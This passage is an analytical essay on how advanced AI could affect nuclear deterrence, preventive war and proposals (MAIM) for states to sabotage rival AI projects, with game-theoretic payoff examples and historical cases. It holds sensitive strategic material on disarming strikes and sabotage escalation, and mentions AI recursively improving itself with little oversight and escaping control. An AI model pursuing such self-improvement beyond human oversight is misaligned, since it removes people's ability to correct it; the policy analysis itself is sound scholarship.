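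That forecast might not hold if science speeds up. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. The field would then make a century's progress by 2040. Before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, sensing science would be fifty years ahead of where American engineers had expected it to be at the end of that submarine's working life. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and sensing research needs slow trials at sea as well as analysis. But even a threefold speed-up would matter because navies build submarines to last for decades.

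Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt, but the American advantage was never large enough for a first strike that would have left the Soviet Union unable to retaliate.

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Software trained on pictures of the launchers, which China parades through Beijing, could search this material and narrow the area an attacker has to hit.

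The attacker would still have to account for the launcher moving after the missile is fired. A launcher that drives at 60 kilometres an hour during a missile's 30-minute flight could end up anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. Pimpale points out that a submarine can fire a missile on a flatter path that covers 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes, which would shrink the circle to about 310 square kilometres. Doubling the launcher's speed would quadruple the area. Roads and terrain would reduce these areas. A weapon that could change course in flight might avoid the problem, but only if the attacker tracked the launcher continuously.

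Silos do not move, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and their missiles are the quickest to launch. The attacker also has to hit all its targets at nearly the same moment, because a launcher it hits ten minutes late may already have fired.

### Blocking the order and stopping the missiles

An attacker might gain time by disabling the systems that detect an attack and carry orders to the forces. The American system has more than 150 components, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts. AI could help to target some of these, but it wouldn't help much against the deepest bunkers, which are hard to destroy even when their location is known. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, note that some American, Russian and Chinese command bunkers lie at least 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

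AI could matter most in cyberattacks, an area outsiders know little about compared with the others. An intruder would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, and if the intrusion were discovered, it could look like preparation for war. That risk would also keep the intruder from testing its malware on the real system, so it would have to rely on a model of it built from limited information.

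A cyberattack could help an attacker even if it only delayed retaliation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, describes an attack in which the loss of commanders and communications paralyses the victim for minutes or hours. The attacker uses that time to hunt for launchers it missed, and missile defences intercept whatever the victim still manages to fire. This is more plausible than destroying all of the victim's nuclear forces at once. However, some states have prepared for losing their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and Russia built a system to trigger retaliation automatically. An attack on command systems that prevents the launch of land-based missiles may therefore have no effect on submarines.

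Missile defence has to track hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads, all in less than 30 minutes. AI could improve the tracking and sorting, but the defence might still be too expensive. Winter-Levy says Washington is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a shield that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

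Pimpale thinks AI could change this by altering the price of adding one more weapon. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, the defender has the advantage. These prices are only illustrative, and one interceptor per missile is optimistic for a shield based in space, because most interceptors in orbit are over the wrong part of the Earth at any given time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors, which would cost more than $160 million even at Pimpale's lower price.

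The cost comparison looks better for an attacker whose shield has to stop only the survivors of a first strike. Suppose the rival spends $100 million on another 100 missiles and launches all its survivors together. If the strike destroys 95% of the rival's missiles, five of the extra ones survive, and the interceptors for them cost $800 million. If it destroys 99.5%, an average of half an extra missile survives, and the interceptors cost $80 million. The attacker therefore spends less than the rival only if the strike destroys nearly every missile, not counting the cost of the strike itself.

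A missile shield would also not stop bombs delivered in other ways. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities before a war began. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel very long distances to its target.

### The dispute over decisive advantage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect superintelligence to accelerate military invention in general, so their case does not depend on any single technology. If only one state had it, that state might develop "superweapons" and gain a strategic monopoly before its rivals could respond. The argument from history is weak on this point, since deterrence survived long-range missiles and multiple warheads partly because they arrived slowly enough for the other side to adapt.

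Pimpale offers a more modest version, in which AI makes military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s and so makes existing ideas affordable. The evidence for a tenfold saving is thin. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration account for roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require production to become 70% to 80% cheaper. Pimpale expects some of that reduction, because much of the price of aerospace components reflects design and testing, but materials and physical labour would still cost money.

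Fearon's strongest objection is that nobody could test the whole operation. A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and a leader could not learn the true chance that they would all work from any simulation. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, asked in the 80,000 Hours interview whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where every Chinese nuclear weapon was. A strike might succeed despite this uncertainty, but a leader who cannot estimate the odds will usually hold back.

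Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing that combining all the sensor data is computationally intractable, so that even a superintelligent system could not do it. Winter-Levy hesitates to go that far. Intractability results usually concern the hardest cases of a problem, and real cases are often easier, but here the side that is hiding can choose to make the case hard. Geist also thinks AI may be better at deception than detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his phrase for this, a "fog of war machine".

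Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could weaken their case. The risk depends on whether one state can turn AI into a military advantage faster than its rival can adapt. Satellites, drones and interceptors take years to build, and other countries can see them being built. Better analysis of intelligence a state already collects could arrive quickly and without any visible sign. Mobile launchers could therefore become vulnerable before their owner knew it, while submarines probably could not.

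How far one state leads the other in AI also matters. Chinese AI companies are months behind American ones, and the hardware for a disarming strike would take years to build, so China should have time to respond unless AI speeds up construction as much as research. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches a similar conclusion about China but is less confident about Russia, which has a large arsenal but little ability to compete in AI. States with only a few weapons would be easier to disarm than either.

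A decisive strategic advantage has to last, so disarming a rival is not quite the same as gaining one. Patell and Guest (2026) report in *Demonstrating Restraint* that Coates, in a manuscript, considers such an advantage unlikely even for the only state with powerful AI, because too many demanding technical conditions would have to hold. They listed the manuscript as forthcoming in February 2026, so its reasoning is hard to assess. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that technological superiority does not guarantee political control, as the United States discovered in Afghanistan.

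A state with superior AI might also gain a great deal without disarming its rivals. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, which the stronger side wins, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. Superior AI would not necessarily help in a crisis over the weaker state's survival, because that state cares more about its survival than anyone else does. It could help in disputes over less vital interests, especially if the state with better AI seems able to limit the damage from retaliation.

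### What a threatened state can do

A state that fears for its arsenal can add weapons, spread them out, disguise them or prepare to fire them sooner. Adding launchers helps little against a highly effective strike. If the attacker has a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher, doubling the number from 100 to 200 only reduces its chance of destroying them all from 90% to 82%. Decoys can help much more. If 100 launchers are hidden among 900 convincing fakes and the attacker has 500 warheads available, about 50 real launchers will escape attack. Decoys and netting over roads are also cheap and don't require advanced AI.

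Other countermeasures protect the weapons but make an accident or a mistaken launch more likely. Trucks carrying nuclear missiles will crash more often if they drive faster. A state that fears interception of its signals may communicate less with its launchers and let their crews decide when to fire. This makes retaliation harder to prevent, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war.

Launch on warning, firing when sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed, is the most dangerous response. Suppose that launching by mistake would cost a state 100, and that losing its weapons to a real attack before it could use them would cost an additional 50. If r is the chance that the warning is real, firing at once looks better when

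r × 50 > (1 − r) × 100,

which means when r is above two-thirds. If the state trusts its weapons to survive, waiting no longer carries the cost of 50, so it has no reason to fire on a warning alone. AI that threatens the weapons could therefore make a false alarm far more dangerous, even if it never causes an attack.

Governments were already strengthening their nuclear forces in 2025 and 2026. President Trump announced the Golden Dome missile shield in January 2025. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, according to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. President Macron announced a larger French arsenal in March 2026, and China is also expanding its forces. Fear of AI explains little of this, since the war in Ukraine, China's build-up and other political disputes are sufficient reasons for it.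 But there are now fewer agreements to restrain an arms race if AI does begin to threaten these forces.

The Irregular Warfare Center describes three powers that are also building AI into their nuclear infrastructure without agreeing on what human control means in practice. Presidents Biden and Xi did agree in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes. Their agreement leaves open how much a leader with ten minutes to decide should rely on an AI system's interpretation of radar data.

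### Why a false belief can be dangerous

States can react in these ways even if the threat is not real, because launch on warning looks attractive to any leader who thinks the weapons will not survive an attack. This is why Mueller treats governments' beliefs as more important than the facts. Pimpale, who thinks a disarming strike could become feasible, expects states to enlarge their arsenals and shorten their decision times before anyone can carry one out.

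The state with the better AI may be mistaken too. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment. In the earlier example, a 95% strike combined with a 90% shield had a 61% chance of escaping retaliation. A government that stood to gain 10 if it escaped retaliation and lose 90 if it didn't would normally reject those odds. If it expected to lose 30 by waiting, perhaps because it thought the other side would fire first, it would accept any risk of retaliation below 40%, including the 39% risk here. But if the AI had overestimated the shield, and the shield stopped only half the missiles, the chance of escaping retaliation would be 8%.

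Fearon considers a planned disarming strike unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in a crisis. A state would find it hard to reassure its rival then, because it cannot easily prove that its AI is unable to find submarines, and revealing what its sensors can do would help the rival hide them. Public boasts add to the fear. Winter-Levy and Lalwani advise American officials to be careful about claims that the first country to build advanced AI will gain a decisive "wonder weapon", since rivals may respond to the claim long before anyone has the weapon.

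## Why a state that is falling behind might attack

A government that expects to lose a race might use force while it still can. Strategists call this a preventive attack, meaning a strike to stop a rival from growing stronger. A pre-emptive attack is a response to the fear that a rival is about to strike. Writers on AI sometimes confuse the two. Katzke and Futerman, for example, use "preemptive" for an attack on an unfinished American superintelligence project, which would be preventive by the usual definition.

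It isn't obvious why rational governments would fight such a war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the observation that both sides lose something by fighting, so some settlement should exist that both would prefer. Suppose two states have even odds of winning a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.2 in the fighting. Each expects 0.3 from a war, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.3.

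Fearon gives two main reasons why states might fight even when some deals would be better for both than war. One is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. The other is the commitment problem. Even if neither side is hiding anything and both know which deals would be better, no court or police force can make them keep one. Fearon argues that this problem explains preventive war.

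### A promise that nobody can enforce

Suppose a rising state and a declining state want the same prize, which is worth 1 in each of two periods. Winning a war in the first period secures the prize for both periods. The rising state would have a 0.4 chance of winning a war in the first period and a 0.9 chance in the second. A war in either period reduces the declining state's payoff by c.

If the declining state fights now, it has a 0.6 chance of gaining 2, so it expects 1.2 − c.

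To avoid war, the rising state can offer the declining state at most the whole prize today, which is worth 1. In the second period, the rising state will be strong and will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 0.1 − c. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 − c to the declining state. If c exceeds 0.1, the declining state would rather give up the second-period prize than fight for it, so the rising state can take all of that prize and peace is worth at most 1.

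| Cost of war, c | Fight now | Keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 0.15 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The declining state attacks if c is below 0.2 and keeps the peace if c is above it. Below 0.1, raising c doesn't affect the choice, because it lowers the value of war and the value of peace by the same amount. (The catastrophe in Tan's model cancelled out in a similar way.) But peace is worth at least 1 however destructive a war would be, so raising c beyond 0.1 lowers only the value of war. Nuclear weapons can therefore keep the peace even when one side is about to become much stronger, because c would be far above 0.2 for a nuclear war.

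When c is 0.15 for both sides, the declining state expects 1.05 from war and the rising state expects 0.65. If the rising state instead handed over all of today's prize and 0.06 of tomorrow's, the declining state would have 1.06 and the rising state 0.94, so both would be better off than if they fought. War happens anyway because the declining state can't trust the rising state to hand over the 0.06 tomorrow, when the rising state could refuse without fearing an attack.

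In this account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack by its rival. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great power over the price of oil. Similarly, Chinese leaders might fear an American lead in AI without expecting an American invasion, if they thought a much stronger United States could dictate terms over Taiwan.

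A state that is falling behind might attack even if the rising state is neither greedy nor dishonest. Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise moderation in the Balkans, but once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more assertive Russian policy, and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one. Fearon doubts that this logic caused the First World War by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the logic did make them much more willing to risk war.

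More openness would not necessarily make an attack less likely, because a preventive war can result partly from the two sides agreeing about how power is shifting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a related example from the 1930s. Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions in the hope of satisfying him, but it became less willing to continue as it learned more. If an inspection of American laboratories showed Chinese leaders that the United States really was a year from a decisive advantage, they might become more inclined to attack.

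### How large the shift has to be

Powell measures the cost of war as d, the share of the prize that fighting destroys. Suppose that the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ and then stay there. If both states care about the distant future almost as much as the present, the declining state attacks when

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, a shift of about 11 percentage points is enough to cause it. If war would destroy a third, the shift has to exceed 50 points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because a probability can't rise by more than 100 points.

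How long the advantage lasts matters as well. Fearon's own model has infinitely many periods, and a payoff in the next period counts for a fraction δ of the same payoff now. With p₁ and p₂ as the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, the declining state attacks when

δ × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − δ)².

This formula sets the limit on c too high, because it assumes that the rising state always leaves its rival something, when in fact it can take everything if war is costly enough. With δ = 0.9 and the same chances of 0.4 and 0.9, the formula implies an attack at any cost below 41, although the prize is worth only 10 even if a state holds it forever. With the assumption corrected, the declining state attacks if c is below 5, which is half of everything at stake, compared with a tenth in the two-period example. A state that expects its rival's advantage to be permanent will accept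 a far more costly war to prevent it.

A large, rapid shift in power also explains some wars that seem to have other causes. When striking first brings an advantage, a state that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first, which Powell treats as a sudden loss of power. The same can happen when states dispute a source of power, such as the Golan Heights, because giving it up weakens a state in every later negotiation.

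AI chips and training runs are sources of power in this sense. A state that agrees to slow its AI programme also gives up some of its future bargaining strength. Fearon showed in later work that states can keep making such concessions without fighting if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. A sudden jump is more dangerous, so steady AI progress might be manageable even if a system that rapidly improves itself would not be.

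The rising state may even prefer to limit its own growth. In the two-period example, the declining state has no reason to attack at any value of c if its rival's later chance of winning is 0.8 or less. When c is 0.15, the rising state would gain by accepting that limit because it would avoid a war. Fearon compares this to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. But the rising state must not be able to quietly remove the limit later, which is hard to ensure with software.

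There are good reasons to be cautious about this theory. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that large, rapid shifts in economic power are "exceedingly rare". Ordinary growth will therefore seldom set off a preventive war, though AI that sped up the whole economy would be an unusual case. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) objects that the standard account does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the examples above, victory settles the dispute permanently only because the model assumes it does, whereas a country that lost its data centres would still have its engineers and would now have a grievance against the attacker.

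Powell adds that a state may attack even without a shift in power, because defending itself forever is too expensive. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, spending 0.1 in every period costs 1 in total, so a war that costs less and would probably remove the threat might look like a saving. A government that faced decades of building decoys and hiding missile launchers from ever-better AI could reason this way.

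### What RAND's researchers expect

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this reasoning to AGI. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables that affect the pressure to attack in RAND's framework: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well the available preventive measures would work, what the state would lose by using them, and whether it thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable anyway. Conflict here includes a stronger rival making excessive demands.

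Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The version now titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* reaches the same conclusions.

The second conclusion holds even though a state with a monopoly is winning, because a leader whose lead is about to disappear is also a declining state, and it has more to fight with than a follower does. Suppose its chance of winning a war is 0.9 while it has the only AGI and will be 0.5 once its rival catches up. With the two-period prize, fighting now is worth 1.8 − c. Peace is worth 1.5 − c if c is below 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The leader attacks if c is below 0.8, which is four times the limit for the follower in the earlier example, even though the shift in power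 is slightly smaller.

At least one historical case is reassuring. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly, although some Americans argued that it should.

In a passage that Clark quotes, the RAND researchers judge an attack most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight. Clark sees an awkward choice for people who advise governments, since explaining how powerful AI might become could make war more likely.

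Leaders who learn from the advice that AI might escape everyone's control have a reason to hold back, as in the trust dilemma, but those who learn that AI will let the winner dominate have a reason to attack. Advisers may find it hard to teach the first lesson without the second, because a system dangerous enough to threaten every country would probably also be a powerful weapon for anyone who could control it.

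Chinese leaders may not yet hold the beliefs that would make an attack attractive. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that more influential figures in China than in America seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. That doubt lowers the risk of an attack for now, but a striking American result could quickly end it and leave the Chinese government little time to think.

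American analysts disagree about how much their country has to fear. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* sees no existential threat in China's pursuit of AI dominance, because Russia is in relative decline and nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure. A government that accepted this would have little reason to start a war over AI. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* is more pessimistic than RAND. It sees a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mostly because of the commitment problem.

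There is also a dispute about whether faster AI development would make an attack more or less likely. In a paper for the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (edited by Jim Mitre and colleagues), Sarah Kreps sees the ambiguous period before AGI as especially dangerous and argues that faster development could make relations more stable. A shorter period would leave less time to organise an attack. But the same shift in power would also happen in fewer months, and in the models of Fearon and Powell, rapid shifts in power make attack attractive.

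A less risky way to reduce the pressure is to make attacks less likely to work. The RAND researchers suggest dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds a strategy around resilience, which aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI rather than to win the race. This is deterrence by denial. In the two-period example, reducing the declining state's chance of winning today from 0.6 to 0.5 is enough to ensure that it no longer gains by attacking, however little the war would harm it. The difficulty is the construction period, when a rival can see that its chance to strike is disappearing.

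### What officials did in an exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called "Two Moonshots", in which participants advised the American president and a facilitator played the national security advisor. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, saying it had crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI.

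Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' views on that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or counter China's, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

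The exercise fits the finding on leaders' beliefs, but the support is fairly weak. Participants arrived with their beliefs, so the exercise cannot show that changing someone's mind about AGI would change their advice. It also covers only the American side. Perhaps the most useful result is that participants wanted a quick way to tell whether a claimed AGI would give its owner a durable lead. Without one, they would have been recommending policy toward a nuclear power based on the company's word or the intelligence agencies' guess.

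### Strikes on nuclear programmes

The closest historical parallel is the effort to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled a dataset of cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking when the two countries had already fought each other, when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two governments had very different foreign-policy interests.

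Attacks on nuclear programs are rare, and many came during existing wars. In the Second World War, the Allies attacked the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, and in the 1980s Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr. The clearest peacetime cases before 2025 are Israel's air raids on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007.

Syria never rebuilt its reactor. The effect of the Osirak raid is harder to judge. Iraq lost a reactor that might have helped it make plutonium, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack turned a drifting effort into a determined secret programme. By the Gulf War ten years later, that programme had brought Iraq close to being able to build a bomb.

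The delay from an attack can be short. Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. In February 2026, eight months after the bombing, Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again.

The Kennedy administration considered using force to stop China from building a nuclear bomb, and in 1963 it sounded out the Soviet Union, which showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 argued that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power, and that an attack might only delay the programme, partly because the United States could not be sure of finding every site. That September, President Johnson and senior officials decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

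In RAND's terms, American officials already saw China as hostile, but the State Department study cast doubt on whether an attack would work and predicted that a Chinese bomb would shift power only slightly. An administration that thought China was about to gain a decisive advantage would have had a much stronger case for striking, and AGI could lead a state to believe that about a rival.

### How far the comparison holds

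Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel or the United States bombed them. China and the United States both have them, so an attack by either on the other would be far more dangerous. The closest exception came in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor while an American-led coalition was already bombing Iraq. The missiles did no serious damage. The record therefore provides a good deal of evidence about strong states attacking weaker ones but very little about nuclear powers attacking each other.

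Delaying a rival by a year or two may be worth more in an AI race than in an effort to keep a country from ever having the bomb, because China's best models are only months behind America's. If an attack set American developers back by a year while Chinese developers kept their pace, China would take the lead. The commitment problem would then be reversed, since the United States would be the declining state and have its own reason to strike before China's lead grew. China might not keep its pace, however, if it depends on copying American models.

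Data centres are also different targets from nuclear sites. They are large, hard to hide and mostly above ground, whereas Iran's most important enrichment plant was deep inside a mountain. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But a developer can copy a trained model to another site, which is impossible with enriched uranium, and would still know how to use replacement chips if an attack destroyed a cluster.

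Some American analysts already take the option seriously. CNAS urges Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI, and the possible measures include strikes on Chinese data centres. Katzke and Futerman consider the reverse case, in which a rival might attack an American project with conventional weapons or cyberattacks, believing that the fighting would stay limited. They see three conditions under which a racing state could avoid this danger: its rivals don't grasp what superintelligence would mean, the project stays secret, or its rivals believe they can still win. Secrecy is unlikely for a project that needs such large facilities.

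A state would attack only if it expected the fighting to stay limited, and how confident it must be depends on how much it is willing to lose. Suppose the attacker loses 2.5% of everything at stake by striking, and would lose five times everything at stake in a nuclear war. A state that will accept an expected loss of 10%, as in the two-period example, attacks only if it thinks the risk of nuclear war is below 1.5%. If it expects its rival's advantage to last forever and will accept an expected loss of 50%, it tolerates a risk of up to 9.5%. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres would probably carry a risk above 1.5%. Covert sabotage, which need not kill anyone or reveal who did it, might carry a risk well below that.

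## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

The best-known proposal for AI deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They want every government to know that rivals would sabotage a bid for AI dominance, so that none attempts one.

### What rivals fear and what they might do

A state that tries to build superintelligence could lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate other countries. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they think AI is hard to control. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, and that even America's allies would worry about a loss of control.

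"Superintelligence Strategy" aims above all to deter "intelligence recursion", its term for a loop in which AI systems design their own successors, when the loop runs with little human oversight. The paper treats this as the most likely route to dominance.

A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project can take increasingly severe measures. It would start with espionage, to learn what the rival is building. It could then use hackers or insiders to damage the work covertly, so that the finished system performs poorly for no clear reason. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. The next step would be missile strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider probably unnecessary. The most severe step would be wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

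"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes measures to limit the danger of these threats. Governments would tell each other which AI activities they would attack and how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would accept inspections, partly carried out by AI systems, and would not fortify their projects against attack.

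Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as a precedent for asking a state to leave its most valuable projects exposed. The treaty limited missile defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence. But it helped to make a first strike pointless, because the victim could always retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on a first strike being effective. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction.

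Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the nuclear comparison was only a teaching aid. Under MAIM, rivals disable a dangerous project before it succeeds, so no one has to retaliate after an attack. In September 2025 they compared this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison became less encouraging five months later, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

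### A prediction and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that great powers will, by default, threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, because the projects are vulnerable and rivals have strong reasons to attack them. It also recommends that governments strengthen and stabilize this arrangement. Oscar Delaney of IAPS, an AI policy institute, considers the prediction and the recommendation separately, since someone could expect sabotage and still think it a bad idea.

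Delaney takes the case in which the United States leads and China is the saboteur. For the prediction to come true, China must expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. It must then attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. Finally, the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives the first of these a probability of about 70%, and each of the others about 60% if the preceding ones hold:

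0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252

The prediction therefore has about a 25% chance of being right. The probabilities for each step are one analyst's judgments, and modest changes to them alter the result substantially. If each step has an 80% chance, the result is 51%, and if each has a 50% chance, it is 12.5%.

The first step is disputed because China might not fall far behind. Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could take the leader to superintelligence before anyone caught up. In that case theft might not be enough, because China has fewer chips to run a stolen model on.

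Whether governments should encourage MAIM depends on what they think would happen without it. Suppose an American government values a future shared with China at 80 and a future that America dominates at 100, and counts both nuclear war and losing control of AI as zero. If developers have a 50% chance of keeping AI under control in a race, racing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. If the delay from MAIM raises that chance to 80%, MAIM is worth 0.8 × 80 = 64 if it stays peaceful, so it is the better choice when its risk of ending in nuclear war is below about 22%. But if developers have a 70% chance of keeping control even in a race, racing is worth 70, and MAIM is worse even with no risk of war.

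A government that wants MAIM should put its data centres in remote places and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. A government that would rather race should fortify its data centres and threaten severe retaliation against anyone who attacks them.

### Stopping a project or slowing it down

Sabotage is mainly a form of deterrence by denial, because it threatens to make the project fail. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis doubts that it could do more than cause delays. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to advanced AI development.) Developers monitor a model closely during training and can restore an earlier saved copy if something damages it. The attack then delays them by roughly the time it took to notice the damage, plus the time needed for repairs.

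Suppose that each attack costs a project d months of work, and that the next attack comes T months later. Between attacks the project advances by T − d months, so the attacks hold it back indefinitely only if

d ≥ T.

To stop a project from advancing, yearly attacks must each set it back by at least a year on average. If each attack sets it back three months, the project runs at three-quarters of its normal speed, and two years of work take about 32 months. If each sets it back six months, the same work takes four years. If only half the attacks succeed, each successful one must set the project back by at least two years.

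Attacks may also become less effective as the target learns from them. Barnett and Scher ask whether a saboteur would eventually run out of methods. If the first attack delays the project by six months and each later attack causes half the delay of the one before, the total delay stays under 12 months no matter how many attacks follow.

Stuxnet, the best-known case of sabotage by software, had a limited effect. The computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, but Abecassis reports that it probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If an attack disabled 11% of an AI project's chips and replacing them took a year, the project would lose about 1.3 months of work. Stopping the project would take about nine such attacks a year, each on different chips. An AI project might be harder to damage this way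 than the Iranian plant, because its hardware can be of several types and belong to several companies, and operators who noticed an attack could switch off the power before it spread.

Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. Development slowed on both sides, but Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted it. A few games among people who know the debate are weak evidence about real governments, but they suggest players don't treat sabotage as a reason to give up.

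If sabotage only causes delays, a state may find it worthwhile to proceed despite the losses. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller raised a related objection in an earlier essay: a state that halts its project under threat loses about as much as it would if the rival carried out the threat.

The earlier deterrence calculation shows how serious this problem is. In it, a state expected to gain 10 if it went ahead unpunished, lose 90 if punished, and lose 30 if it held back, so it held back when the chance of punishment was above 40%. Suppose the only punishment is sabotage, which leaves the state as far behind as if it had held back and also wastes 5 in spending. The loss from punishment falls from 90 to 35, and the threshold rises to 40 / 45, or 89%. If the rival held back too, the state would lose nothing by holding back and only 5 if sabotaged, and the threshold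 would still be 67%.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if the rival keeps going. They argue that protecting a project against sabotage takes money and time, and that threats aimed at especially dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, give the rival a reason to choose safer ones. They want MAIM to delay destabilising projects for some years, until governments can reach a verifiable agreement. They also doubt that any state would pursue superintelligence regardless of the consequences.

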